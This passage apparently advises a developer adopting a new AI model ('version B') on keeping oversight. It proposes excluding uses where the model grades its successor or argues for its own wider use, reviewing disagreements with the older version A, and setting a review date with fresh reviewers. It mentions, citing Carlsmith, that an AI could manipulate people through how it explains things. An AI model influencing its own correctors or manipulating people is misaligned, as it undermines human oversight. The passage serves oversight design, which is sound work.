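The developer should also exclude uses in which version B influences the people or models that would correct it, such as grading its successor or writing the case for its own wider use. Carlsmith's main example of a very high-stakes philosophical question is what counts as manipulation. A capable AI may foresee that people will answer yes if it explains a situation one way and no if it explains it another, so it can't settle just by asking them whether it is manipulating them.

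Keeping version A in service takes little effort. The two versions gave the same answer to 154 of the 200 questions, so if both answer everything, a person needs to review only the disagreements, a little under a quarter of the total. Many of those will be ordinary variation, and rerunning both versions will help identify them. The developer should also label version B's output so that nobody trains a later model on it and then counts that model's agreement as support.

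Before adoption, the developer should write down which results would end the trial and set a date for review, perhaps in a year. By then many new forecasts will have resolved, and the copies trained only for approval will be ready. Some of the reviewers should be people who have never worked with version B, because a year of reading its arguments may have changed its users' standards as well.

The same Forethought episode discussed whether humans who hand decisions to AIs should be able to take them back or should bind themselves not to. Binding would stop people from overruling a wise AI for bad reasons, but it makes sense only for someone far more than 75% certain. The default here should instead be to return to version A if the review doesn't take place or produces no new evidence for version B.
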